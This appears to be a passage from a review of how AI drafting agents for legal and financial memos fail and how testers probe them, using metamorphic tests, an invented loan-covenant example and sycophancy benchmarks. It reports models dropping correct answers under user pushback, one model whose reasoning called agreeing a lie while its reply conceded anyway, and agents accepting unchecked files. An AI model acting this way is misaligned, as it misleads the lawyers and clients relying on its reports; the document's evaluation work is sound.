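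All 19 models damaged the documents, with an average loss of about 50%. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ended with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100, an average loss of about 25%. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly but did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised documents such as earnings statements.

Results from short tests did not reliably predict results from long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but after 20 they had 48.3 and 64.1. GPT-5.4 lost a smaller proportion of its score per round trip, on average, after the first. It scored 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten, whereas losing the same proportion each time would have left it with about 56. Perhaps this is because many later edits repeated earlier ones, and a detail that is already missing can't be lost again.

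The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools to read files, write files and run code did worse than without them, by 6 points on average, even though tools let a model change one line without retyping the rest. The tools were basic, and the researchers note that a better-designed agent might benefit more.

The 25% loss is a drop in a similarity score, which also falls when content disappears, and most memos go through fewer than twenty major reorganisations. These numbers therefore can't be used to predict how many false statements a revised memo will contain. They do suggest that an earlier check can't be relied on after the agent has edited the draft, as the lawyer in *Brooks* discovered.

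*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents' inspections of their own edits are often shallow. Its benchmark, DocOps, has 210 tasks that require changes to Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program opens each finished file and tests whether the agent made the requested change and left the rest intact. The best setup, GPT-5.5 running in Codex with written instructions for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks.

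The most common failure was what Jiang and colleagues call a semantic verification gap, where an agent accepts a file that looks right without checking whether it works. In one of their examples, a spreadsheet had plausible numbers, but formulas in some key cells were missing or wrong. In a valuation model, a typed-in total can be correct when the agent delivers it but wrong once someone changes an assumption.

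The evidence for the self-checking part is weaker than the category's name implies. Jiang and colleagues put a failure in this category if the agent produced a file that broke one of the task's specific requirements, so it includes both agents that checked carelessly and agents that never checked. The results do show that the agent's own process often let such errors through.

### Where legal agents go wrong

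Luo and colleagues looked only at finished memos, but Zhou and colleagues also examined the steps that legal agents took to reach an answer. They tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. An AI judge used a checklist to examine each agent's reasoning, tool use and answer for 27 kinds of error, from nonexistent statutes to misread search results.

Even the best combination made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. This rate is not a baseline for ordinary legal work, because Zhou and colleagues selected hard questions. They kept a multiple-choice or similar closed question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. The judge also counted errors in intermediate steps, many of which a client would never see.

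Across three agent designs running GPT-5.4, the share of attempts with a procedural error, such as misusing a tool or skipping a step, ranged from 46.2% to 66.6%, while the share with an error about the law stayed at about 90%. At least for this model, organising the agent better seems to prevent some procedural errors but not to reduce legal ones.

On questions with a definite answer, 68% of the correct responses had at least one legal error in their reasoning, and 37% had a procedural one. These errors matter more in a memo than they might on an exam, because the client is paying partly for the reasoning, and a lawyer who knows the conclusion is right may be less inclined to check the statute cited for it.

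Legal errors also clustered. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared together 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Agents that confused the rank of legal sources also tended to confuse competing doctrinal positions, at 7.1 times the chance rate. Zhou and colleagues infer that such errors share a cause, so a reviewer who finds one should look for the other. That advice is sensible, but part of the pattern may come from the questions. A question about an appeal usually involves a deadline too, so the agent can get both wrong.

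### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Earlier studies of AI errors in law mostly tested models on single questions. Demir summarises two of the best known. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering, and found hallucinations on 17 to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free.

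Those figures are shares of answers that contain an error, while the 1 to 2% in the investment memos is a share of claims, and an answer to a legal query usually contains several claims. The lower rate in the memos therefore doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away. At a claim error rate of 2%, the formula predicts at least one error in 18% of answers with ten claims, which is within the range that Magesh and colleagues found. The tasks also differ, since the memo agents received the right documents and the legal tools had to find them.

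Comparing successive models on the same task is a fairer way to look for progress. Demir cites a study of citations generated by eight generations of ChatGPT models, which found no consistent decline in hallucinations. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is decent evidence against assuming that each new release will be more reliable, but it may not apply to the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models in the 2026 audits. Inventing citations is also a different problem from misreporting a figure in a supplied document. Luo and colleagues tested only one model from each developer, so we can't tell from their audit whether misreported figures are becoming rarer.

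## Controlled changes to the input

An audit shows how often agents make errors with a particular set of documents, but not why. To look for a cause, reviewers make one planned change to the source bundle, called a perturbation, then run the agent again and compare the two drafts.

### Comparing two drafts without an answer key

The method comes from software testing, where people have used it since 1998 on programs whose correct output is hard to work out. Someone who can't calculate the square of a large number can still check that a program gives the same result for that number and its negative. This is metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write each check as an implication:

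*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two inputs, and *f*(*x*) is the system's output for an input. If the inputs have the relationship *R*ᵢ, the outputs must have the relationship *R*ₒ. This implication is called a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, explain that it must be a necessary property, meaning that every correct system has it. If two outputs violate it, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

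In an invented example, a lender asks an agent for a memo on whether a borrower has kept to its loan agreement. The agreement contains a covenant, a promise that net debt (debt minus cash) will not exceed 3.75 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The accounts show net debt of $420 million and EBITDA of $120 million, a ratio of 3.5, so the borrower is within the limit. A reviewer could make four kinds of change to the input.

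| Kind of change | Edit to the source bundle | What the new memo should report |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | The same accounts arrive as a spreadsheet instead of a PDF | Still 3.5 times, within the limit |
| Fact altered | EBITDA becomes $105 million | 4.0 times, a breach |
| Fact removed | EBITDA is missing | The documents do not allow the calculation |
| Contradiction added | A footnote gives EBITDA as $105 million, while the main table still gives $120 million | Both figures, and that the answer depends on which is right |

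The reviewer can run any of these tests without a reference memo, and can check the response to an altered fact without knowing the correct ratio. If EBITDA falls from 120 to 105 and net debt stays the same, the ratio of net debt to EBITDA must rise by a factor of 120/105, whatever it was before. This helps with a real bundle of documents, where working out the correct ratio could take an analyst an afternoon.

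But both memos can be wrong and still pass. Suppose the agent fails to subtract $60 million of cash and uses total debt of $480 million. It reports 4.0 times from the original accounts and 4.57 times from the altered ones. Both ratios are too high, but they pass because the ratio rises by the right factor.

Testing with only one kind of change can also give bad agents high scores. An agent that ignored the accounts and always wrote "3.5 times" would pass every test that preserves the input's meaning. An agent that refused to calculate anything would pass those tests too, along with every test that removes a fact. Altering a figure so that the correct answer changes would expose both agents.

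The contradiction is the hardest case to score. If the instructions rank the sources, as the prompt in Luo and colleagues' memo study did, the agent may be right to pick one figure over the other. But here both figures are in the same set of accounts, so a ranking of documents doesn't help, and the choice of figure determines whether the borrower is within the limit or in breach.

### Changes that should make no difference

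Most published experiments use changes that keep the input's meaning, probably because they are the easiest to produce in bulk. In the newest of these experiments, *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) converted the same content into four file formats, including plain text and CSV (a simple table format), and uploaded the files to four AI systems. They ran the systems 48,000 times in total across four sets of tasks.

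On average, the decision differed between formats in 41.33% of instances. In one example, GPT-4o had to decide from two patients' records who needed care more urgently. It correctly concluded that neither did when given a text file, but picked Patient A based on the patients' occupations when given a CSV file. A data room may well hold the same accounts as both a PDF and a spreadsheet, so this kind of instability could affect a covenant memo.

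However, we can't attribute the whole 41.33% to format. Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs and found that decisions were often unstable, with an average violation rate of 45.33% on their stability test. If a system sometimes reaches different decisions on the same file, some of the disagreement between formats would have occurred without any conversion. A fair estimate of the effect of format would compare disagreement between formats with disagreement between repeated runs in one format.

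The facts each system cited for its decision changed significantly in 25.14% of instances, and in 36.44% of those cases the decision stayed the same. So in roughly 9% of all instances, the system reached the same decision but cited significantly different facts. A reviewer who compared only the final line of two covenant memos would miss this change, which matters to a partner who has to defend the conclusion to a client.

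*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment in finance, a benchmark called FailSafeQA built from the annual reports of American companies. Each of its 220 examples pairs a long extract from a report with a request that the extract can answer. Kamble and colleagues rewrote each request in three ways: with spelling mistakes, as a terse search-engine query, and in the words of someone who doesn't know finance ("Why did the company make more money in 2017?"). They also added simulated errors to the extract, like those made by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scans into text.

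An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark. A model's robustness score is the share of examples in which it passed all five versions (the original request, the three rewrites and the damaged extract). OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 24 models, passing 98% of the original requests and scoring 0.90 for robustness.

This definition of robustness requires a model to pass all five versions of an example, so the score can be lower than the pass rate on any single version. GPT-4o passed between 92% and 95% of examples in each version taken separately, but passed all five versions in only 85% of examples. Even five identical copies of a request would produce some drop like this if the model's answers varied from run to run. The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that a typical damaged input lowers GPT-4o's pass rate by ten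 points.

There is less evidence from law. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini models on law exam questions in English and German. In one test, they inserted a random character next to each character with 30% probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on multiple-choice questions stayed at 74% in English and fell by 4 percentage points in German. On open questions, which an AI judge marked from 1 to 5, its score fell by 0.12 points in English and 0.43 in German.

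Replacing words lowered scores more. Ioannou and colleagues used a smaller language model, BERT, to swap about 15% of the words for others that fit the context, and scores fell on both kinds of question, particularly the open ones. The drop may partly reflect changes in the questions' meaning rather than a weakness in the tested models, because words that fit the same context, such as "landlord" and "tenant", don't always mean the same thing. If a swap changes the facts of an exam question, the old answer may no longer be right, and a model that gives a different one may have read the question correctly.

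The same study also shows how much the wording of the instruction can affect accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated clauses from online terms of service as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. A firmer instruction, which told the model to focus on legal effects and not to hesitate over a strong rating, increased its accuracy on the same English clauses by half, to 66%. A tester who edits a contract and also rewords the prompt therefore can't tell which change affected the result.

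### When the answer is not in the documents

FailSafeQA also tests how models respond when the information they need is missing. Kamble and colleagues gave each model the request either with no document, as if an upload had failed, or with an irrelevant document. In both cases, the model should decline to answer and explain the problem. Kamble and colleagues call the average pass rate on these two versions context grounding.

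| Model | Robustness | Grounding, all requests | Grounding, questions | Grounding, text generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to drafting agents. All 24 models were worse at declining when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. Only 17% of the examples, about 37, were writing requests, so the exact scores are imprecise, but the gap is large for most models. Perhaps leaving a gap in a finished text seems less acceptable than answering a question with "I don't know."

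The scores that Kamble and colleagues published for 24 models don't support a general trade-off between robustness (answering despite damaged inputs) and grounding (declining when there is nothing to answer from). The two have a mildly positive correlation, mostly because several small models were bad at both. Qwen2.5-32B matched GPT-4o on robustness and did far better on grounding, so a model can apparently do well on both. Kamble and colleagues do describe a trade-off, although they say that the link needs more research.

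The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes the top-ranked model, Palmyra-Fin. Its combined score was 0.81, just ahead of Qwen2.5-32B's 0.80, and they chose a formula that gives more weight to grounding, Palmyra-Fin's best result. The judge was another Qwen model. All the models are also old by now, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would invent a missing figure.

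An agent will probably notice a missing document more easily than a missing number. In the covenant example, the agent would have hundreds of pages about the right borrower and lack only EBITDA, so it might take a figure from another quarter or estimate one from revenue. The legal counterpart is a request for authority on a point that no case supports, which bears on whether agents signal their own doubt.

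### False alarms and missed errors

The best evidence on how far a reviewer can trust a violated relation comes from an experiment by Cho and colleagues. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, and built a tool called LLMORPH that applies 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on three models (a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2) with four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

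In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a real fault in GPT-4o. They told the model that the area in which a glacier forms is a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. That statement doesn't answer the question, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". When they added random spaces to the input, which didn't change its meaning, the model wrongly replied "cirque".

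The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests on average. GPT-4 did best with 14% and Hermes 2 worst with 21%. The rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%. The relation with the highest rate swapped two people or things in a question about their relationship, so that the answer should reverse, for instance from "parent" to "child". A contract reviewer would want to try a similar swap with borrower and guarantor.

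Cho and colleagues checked 967 of the violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the edit had changed the text too much or too little. One edit meant to add a typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a human reader might not recognise either. Other false alarms came from the way the tool compared answers. Its similarity score sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer answer that meant the same. In another case, a model described Charles II once as the son of Charles I and once as his successor, and both answers were correct.

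*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a similarity score used in this way effectively becomes part of the standard of correctness. It would be a poor standard for memos, because a memo that reports a ratio of 3.5 times and compliance may share nearly every word with one that reports 4.0 times and a breach. It seems better to extract the ratio, the conclusion and the cited source from each draft and compare those.

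Missed errors may be a bigger problem than false alarms. The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could see how often a model passed a test after answering the original input wrongly. This happened in about 27% of all tests, while in about 10% the model answered wrongly and failed. So when the original answer was wrong, the model still passed nearly three quarters of the time. Some of those "wrong" answers were probably acceptable alternatives, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand a lightly edited copy in the same way. In about 11% of all tests, the model answered the original input correctly but failed the test, and checking only the original answers would have missed those failures.

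### From one failure to a stated condition

A single failed test needs follow-up because it can have several causes. If the reviewer lowers EBITDA to $105 million and the covenant memo still reports a ratio of 3.5, the agent may have ignored the new figure, it may have made a one-off error, or the test may be faulty.

Rerunning both versions is the easiest check. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to prevent it. If the agent reports 3.5 in eight of ten runs on the altered bundle, the failure is worth pursuing, but a rare slip is more likely if it does so only once. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests until they had ten runs of each. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer.

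Rerunning a test doesn't show that it was fair, though. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This is expected, because when an edit accidentally changes the right answer, the test records a failure each time a model reads the edited text correctly. A failure that appears in every run may therefore be a reason to reread the edit.

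Next, the reviewer can shorten the input. The bundle might have 300 pages. The reviewer removes half of them, keeping the accounts and the covenant, and runs the agent again. If the agent still reports 3.5, the removed pages were not needed for the failure. If it now reports 4.0, the failure depended on something in those pages, so the reviewer puts them back and removes others. Suppose the reviewer repeats this until only the accounts, the covenant and one other page remain. That page is a certificate from the previous quarter in which the borrower's finance director reported a ratio of 3.5.

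This suggests the agent copied the old ratio instead of calculating the new one. If so, the memo from the unaltered bundle was right only because the ratio happened to be 3.5 in both quarters. An audit would have marked that memo as correct.

To test the idea, the reviewer changes one factor at a time. If the reviewer changes the figure in the old certificate to 3.2 and the agent then reports 3.2, the agent almost certainly took the number from there. If the reviewer removes the certificate, the agent should report 4.0. The reviewer might then restore the certificate and make its date more prominent, to see whether the agent overlooked the date or ignored it. Changing the date and the number together would save a run but make the result hard to interpret. The reviewer should also repeat the main comparison in the full bundle, because an agent may treat three pages differently from 300.

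Any additional page of figures might still have confused the agent. Reviewers can test for this with a matched control, which is a harmless change of the same size and in the same place as the tested one. Here the reviewer could replace the certificate with another page from the previous quarter, equally long and with a similar table, that gives a ratio unrelated to the covenant, such as how many times profits cover interest payments. If the agent makes as many errors with this page, the old debt ratio isn't the cause.

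The final step is to confirm the result on documents that were not used in the search. Someone who tests 20 factors that have no effect, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The same problem affects adversarial probing, in which a tester uses the agent's earlier answers to search for inputs that make it fail.

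If the result holds up, the reviewer can say that when the bundle contains an earlier certificate with a debt ratio, the agent sometimes reports that ratio as the current one, and the lender may miss a breach. This identifies which inputs cause the error but doesn't explain what happens inside the model. *From Untestable to Testable* contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failing test leads to specific code that somebody can fix.

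### Measuring the effect on new bundles

Suppose the reviewer now collects 200 new source bundles and has the agent write two memos from each, one from the clean bundle and one from the same bundle with an old certificate added. In every bundle, the old ratio differs from the current one. The results, which are invented like the rest of the example, look like this:

| | Right with the certificate | Wrong with the certificate | Total |
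|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 174 | 20 | 194 |
| Wrong when clean | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The error rate rises from 6 in 200 (3%) to 24 in 200 (12%), a difference of 9 percentage points. The 174 bundles with two correct memos and the four with two wrong ones contribute nothing to this difference. It comes from the 22 bundles where the two memos had different outcomes. With *b* = 20 bundles that were wrong only with the certificate, *c* = 2 that were wrong only when clean, and *n* = 200 bundles in all, the difference and its standard error are

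difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 18 / 200 = 0.09

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(22 − 1.62) / 200 ≈ 0.0226

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 4.6 to 13.4 points. The effect could therefore be about 50% smaller or larger than the estimate, but chance alone is a poor explanation for it. If the certificate made no difference, each of the 22 bundles would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 experiments.

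Treating the two sets of memos as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from about 3.9 to 14.1 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a difficult bundle is difficult in both versions, so part of the variation cancels out. The effect is small here because only four bundles led to wrong memos in both versions.

The calculation assumes that the bundles are independent. In Luo and colleagues' audit, each company supplied 12 bundles. If the reviewer's 200 bundles had a similar structure, one company with a confusing certificate could account for several of the 20 errors, and the true interval would be wider. To address this, the reviewer could treat each company as a unit or use one bundle per company.

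This experiment should also include the matched control as a third version of every bundle. If the harmless page leads to 7 wrong memos, the certificate explains nearly all of the increase. If it leads to 20, most of the increase comes from adding a page of old figures, and the stated condition is too narrow.

The 12% error rate applies only to bundles with an old certificate, and not every loan file has one. If a quarter of real files do, and the rest resemble the clean bundles, the overall error rate would be 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 3% = 5.25%. The experiment alone is not enough to calculate the overall rate, because that rate depends on what is in the lender's own files.

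### Valid relations and realistic noise

These tests rely on the reviewer correctly judging how the output should change, and in law and accounting that takes some expertise. Cho and colleagues' catalogue shows that the same edit can have different effects on different tasks. Changing the tense of a sentence should not affect a model's judgment of how positive a text is, but it should change the answer to some yes-or-no questions. In a loan file, "the borrower meets the covenant" and "the borrower met the covenant" may refer to different quarters. The catalogue also lists shuffling sentences as a change that preserves meaning, which is risky in a contract with a clause that begins "notwithstanding the above".

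Loan agreements usually set their own definition of EBITDA, which may let the borrower add back certain costs. Replacing the term with "operating profit before depreciation" could therefore change the ratio, even though it looks like a paraphrase. A lawyer needs to check even the altered figure in the example. A ratio of 4.0 is above the limit, but the lender may have waived the covenant for that quarter, in which case a memo reporting a breach would be wrong.

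Accounts are also full of figures that depend on each other. If the reviewer changes EBITDA to 105 in one table but leaves the profit and depreciation figures that add up to 120, the accounts contradict themselves, and an agent that questions the change deserves credit. Deleting the EBITDA line doesn't withhold the figure if the agent can calculate it from the lines above. One solution is to generate the accounts of an invented company from a spreadsheet, so that changing one figure updates all the figures that depend on it.

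Another advantage of invented companies is that a model can't remember their real figures. Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes did suspiciously well on heavily garbled inputs, and thought the models had probably seen the datasets in training. An agent given an altered Home Depot filing might likewise report the real figure from memory. That would be a failure to follow the source bundle, but it may not occur with a private borrower whose accounts were never public.

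FailSafeQA simulates scanning errors by randomly deleting, replacing and inserting characters, with the chance of an error at any character capped at 10%. GPT-4o passed as many requests with the corrupted extracts as with clean ones. But a reader can usually reconstruct a garbled word from its context, while a scan that turns 120 into 129 produces a plausible number with no visible damage. Real scans can also merge two rows of a table. A good score on random noise is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle a bad scan of a balance sheet correctly.

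None of these experiments altered a figure in a filing or contract and then checked whether a complete memo changed to match. For realistic test material, a reviewer could print and scan real accounts, or use accounts that a company published and later corrected. In the second case, the company rather than the tester has changed the facts, and its explanation of the correction lists what should differ between a memo drafted from the original accounts and one drafted from the corrected accounts.

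## False premises and pressure from the person giving instructions

An instruction can produce a wrong document even when every source is accurate and nobody is trying to deceive the agent. In the loan example, suppose the partner misreads a table and writes, "The borrower has breached its debt covenant. Draft a memo on the lender's remedies." The accounts show a ratio of 3.5 against a limit of 3.75, so there is no breach. An agent that accepts the partner's claim could describe default interest and early repayment correctly, cite the right clauses, and still lead the lender to demand money that isn't due yet.

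That instruction contains a false premise, a wrong assumption built into the request. The agent can also fail later. If it correctly reports a ratio of 3.5 and the partner replies, "No, they're in breach," it may rewrite the memo to match. Abandoning or bending a correct answer to agree with the user, without new evidence, is called sycophancy. The resulting memo may look the same as one from an agent that accepted the false premise, but that agent may never have calculated the ratio.

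Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a lawsuit, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT allegedly helped turn a user's belief into a court filing. The account is based on allegations rather than findings. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability dispute with the insurer in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he replied that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly said yes and, after she fired her lawyers, drafted a motion for her.

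Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that a model is probably most likely to build on mistaken legal premises when the user has no lawyer. This is plausible, and Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that models often fail to correct a wrong legal assumption in a question. But Lou and Shin's experiments tested only typing errors and irrelevant filler text, not mistaken premises.

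The wording of a request seems to matter too. *It agrees because you pushed back* summarises research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found almost no sycophancy when users phrased a claim as a question and markedly more when they asserted it. It also cites BrokenMath, a mathematics test in which GPT-5 tried to prove false statements in 29% of cases. Asking for a proof is a bit like asking for a legal brief, since in both cases the person asking assumes that the conclusion has support.

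### A memo built on the client's story

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a client's account turns into legal analysis. It uses 461 disputes from Chinese and American court decisions. Legal experts wrote each fact twice, as the client believed it and as it appeared in the court record. About two thirds of the facts were in dispute. An AI model then played the client, using only the client's version. The model under test could interview this client for up to ten turns before writing a memo, and a panel of AI judges compared the memo with both versions.

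GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It covered 84% of the facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in the memo. Handling a disputed fact correctly usually meant correcting or qualifying the client's version. The model also addressed 54% of the legal points the experts considered necessary.

The judges also scored Fidelity, which measures whether the interview supports the memo's claims. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and got a perfect Fidelity score, but it scored 0.1 out of 1 for handling the facts and zero for the legal issues. It asked many relevant questions but then accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

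A reviewer who checked that memo only against the interview would find nothing wrong with it.

Zhang and colleagues treat high coverage combined with poor handling of the facts as a signal of sycophancy, but a model that lacked knowledge of employment law would show the same pattern. A tester could separate the two causes by giving the model the same facts in neutral terms, without the client's theory, and seeing whether the memo improves. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. Legal experts agreed with the AI judges on 95.5% of 422 items, but those items covered the questions asked and the legal issues, not the handling of facts.

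Each case ran with four kinds of client, and models did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little than with clients who challenged them. In one case about an online report, a reluctant client gave evasive answers about how the photo was masked and where the report came from. Although the client didn't push for a favourable memo, Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps in the client's favour, assuming without support that the report was fabricated and that the person in the photo was identifiable.

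### Whether the model knew the answer

A model that gives a wrong answer after a challenge may have been wrong from the start, so the answer alone doesn't prove sycophancy. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) therefore asked each question without pressure first. They tested GPT-5.4 mini and two small open models on general-knowledge questions in six languages.

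On questions about common misconceptions, one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its answer in about 65% of trials. It gave up a correct answer in only 23% of trials. In another 41%, it changed an answer that was already wrong, and some of those changes may have been improvements, since the count includes any change of answer.

In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played a user with a firm but mistaken belief, who argued with each model for up to 25 turns and found a new argument each time. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false belief as generally true in its own voice. *SPINE* reports errors at the first turn in a separate column. The table covers 100 questions with a false premise, such as one that assumed traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

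| Model | Failed at turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | By turn 5, excluding first-turn failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 48% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 70% | 90% | 32% |

The published collapse rates over five turns include first-turn failures. This makes Olmo, a small open model, look less resistant to pressure than Gemini, because most of Olmo's failures occurred on the first turn. Among the questions that each model first answered correctly, Olmo later failed on 32% and Gemini on 48%. This comparison still isn't entirely fair, because the 63 questions that Olmo got right were probably the easier ones.

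Tang and colleagues call the first-turn failures "ignorance", which may be the wrong word for some of them. The opening question already contains the false premise, so a model might go along with the user even if it could explain correctly how traffic lights work. To check, a tester would have to ask a neutral question in a separate session, such as "How do traffic lights detect cars?" In the loan example, the tester would ask whether the borrower is within its limit before testing an instruction that assumes a breach.

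Models also change correct answers for no obvious reason. As a matched control, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same conversation without the line of pressure and asks for the answer again. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adjusts its score for erratic changes in a test on medical questions.

### One challenge or a series of them

The main study of pressure on legal answers is *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. It tested models on 180 questions, mainly on American law, including bar-exam problems and contract clauses. Simulated users pushed back on the models' answers without offering any legal support. Across 6,305 interactions, models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On questions with four options, they adopted the wrong answer the tester had planted in 49.6% of cases, more often than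 if they had switched at random among the three wrong options.

A model's legal knowledge was a poor guide to how well it resisted pressure. First-turn accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 68.9%, while scores on the study's sycophancy index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78.

The model that best resisted users claiming to be attorneys gave way on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. Pokharel and Agrawal found something similar outside law. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% and 48% of its correct answers on two sets of questions after a flat contradiction ("That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer."). It gave up no more than 18% under any other kind of pressure, including emotional appeals and claims that most people disagreed. A test that concentrates on credentials could therefore miss failures that occur when a partner simply disagrees.

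This also helps to explain why different tests rank models differently. In the ICML study, one model came second on an index that gives extra weight to claims of authority, but kept its correct answers through a series of challenges on fewer than 7% of questions. A test with a single challenge measures how often one push succeeds. In a sequential test, the model must withstand every push, so its weakest point matters more. If *p*ₜ is the chance that challenge *t* overturns an answer that has held so far, the share of answers that survive *k* challenges is

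*S* = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose a hypothetical Model A abandons 5% of its correct answers when a user claims to be an attorney and 70% when a user simply disagrees, while Model B abandons 30% in both cases. An index that gives authority claims 75% of the weight and simple disagreement 25% scores A at about 21% and B at 30%, so A looks safer. But if the models face both challenges in turn, and each has the same effect as it does alone, A keeps 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of its correct answers and B keeps 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%.

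Real challenges won't be independent like this. More answers survive than the formula predicts if the model abandons the same weak answers under every challenge, and fewer survive if earlier challenges make it more likely to change its answer under later ones.

The SPINE results show how much the length of the test can matter. Gemini and DeepSeek were level after five turns, but after ten Gemini had collapsed on 93% of the questions and DeepSeek on 76%. On another 100 questions, which rested on stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on none by turn 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9%. By turn 25, the rates were 20% and 21%. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) also finds that single questions miss concessions that appear over several turns of argument.

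Whether the user responds to what the model says also matters. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed on 50% of the false-premise questions when the simulated user adapted its arguments, and on 20% when the challenges came from a fixed script. The five-turn figures seem more relevant to a law firm than the 25-turn figures, because few partners will challenge a model for that long.

Tang and colleagues also found that the model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening, so the difference isn't good evidence that emotion works better. Assigning tactics at random would show whether it does. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the tested models, although a human reviewer agreed with 88 of 100 of its verdicts.

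For models that showed their reasoning, Tang and colleagues checked whether that reasoning still contained the correct fact when the model gave in. On false-premise questions, it did in 83% of the cases where DeepSeek gave in and 50% of the cases where Claude did. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning stated that agreeing would be a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Giving such a model more facts might not help much.

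### Misleading authority and risky subjects

Pressure can also come from text that looks authoritative. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one regulation repeals another. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct legal texts, and then with texts altered to point towards a wrong answer. The prompt allowed them to discount anything that seemed misleading.

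GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 62.6% from memory, 92.5% with the correct texts and 13.4% with the altered ones. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the altered texts led it towards wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 31.8% with the altered texts.

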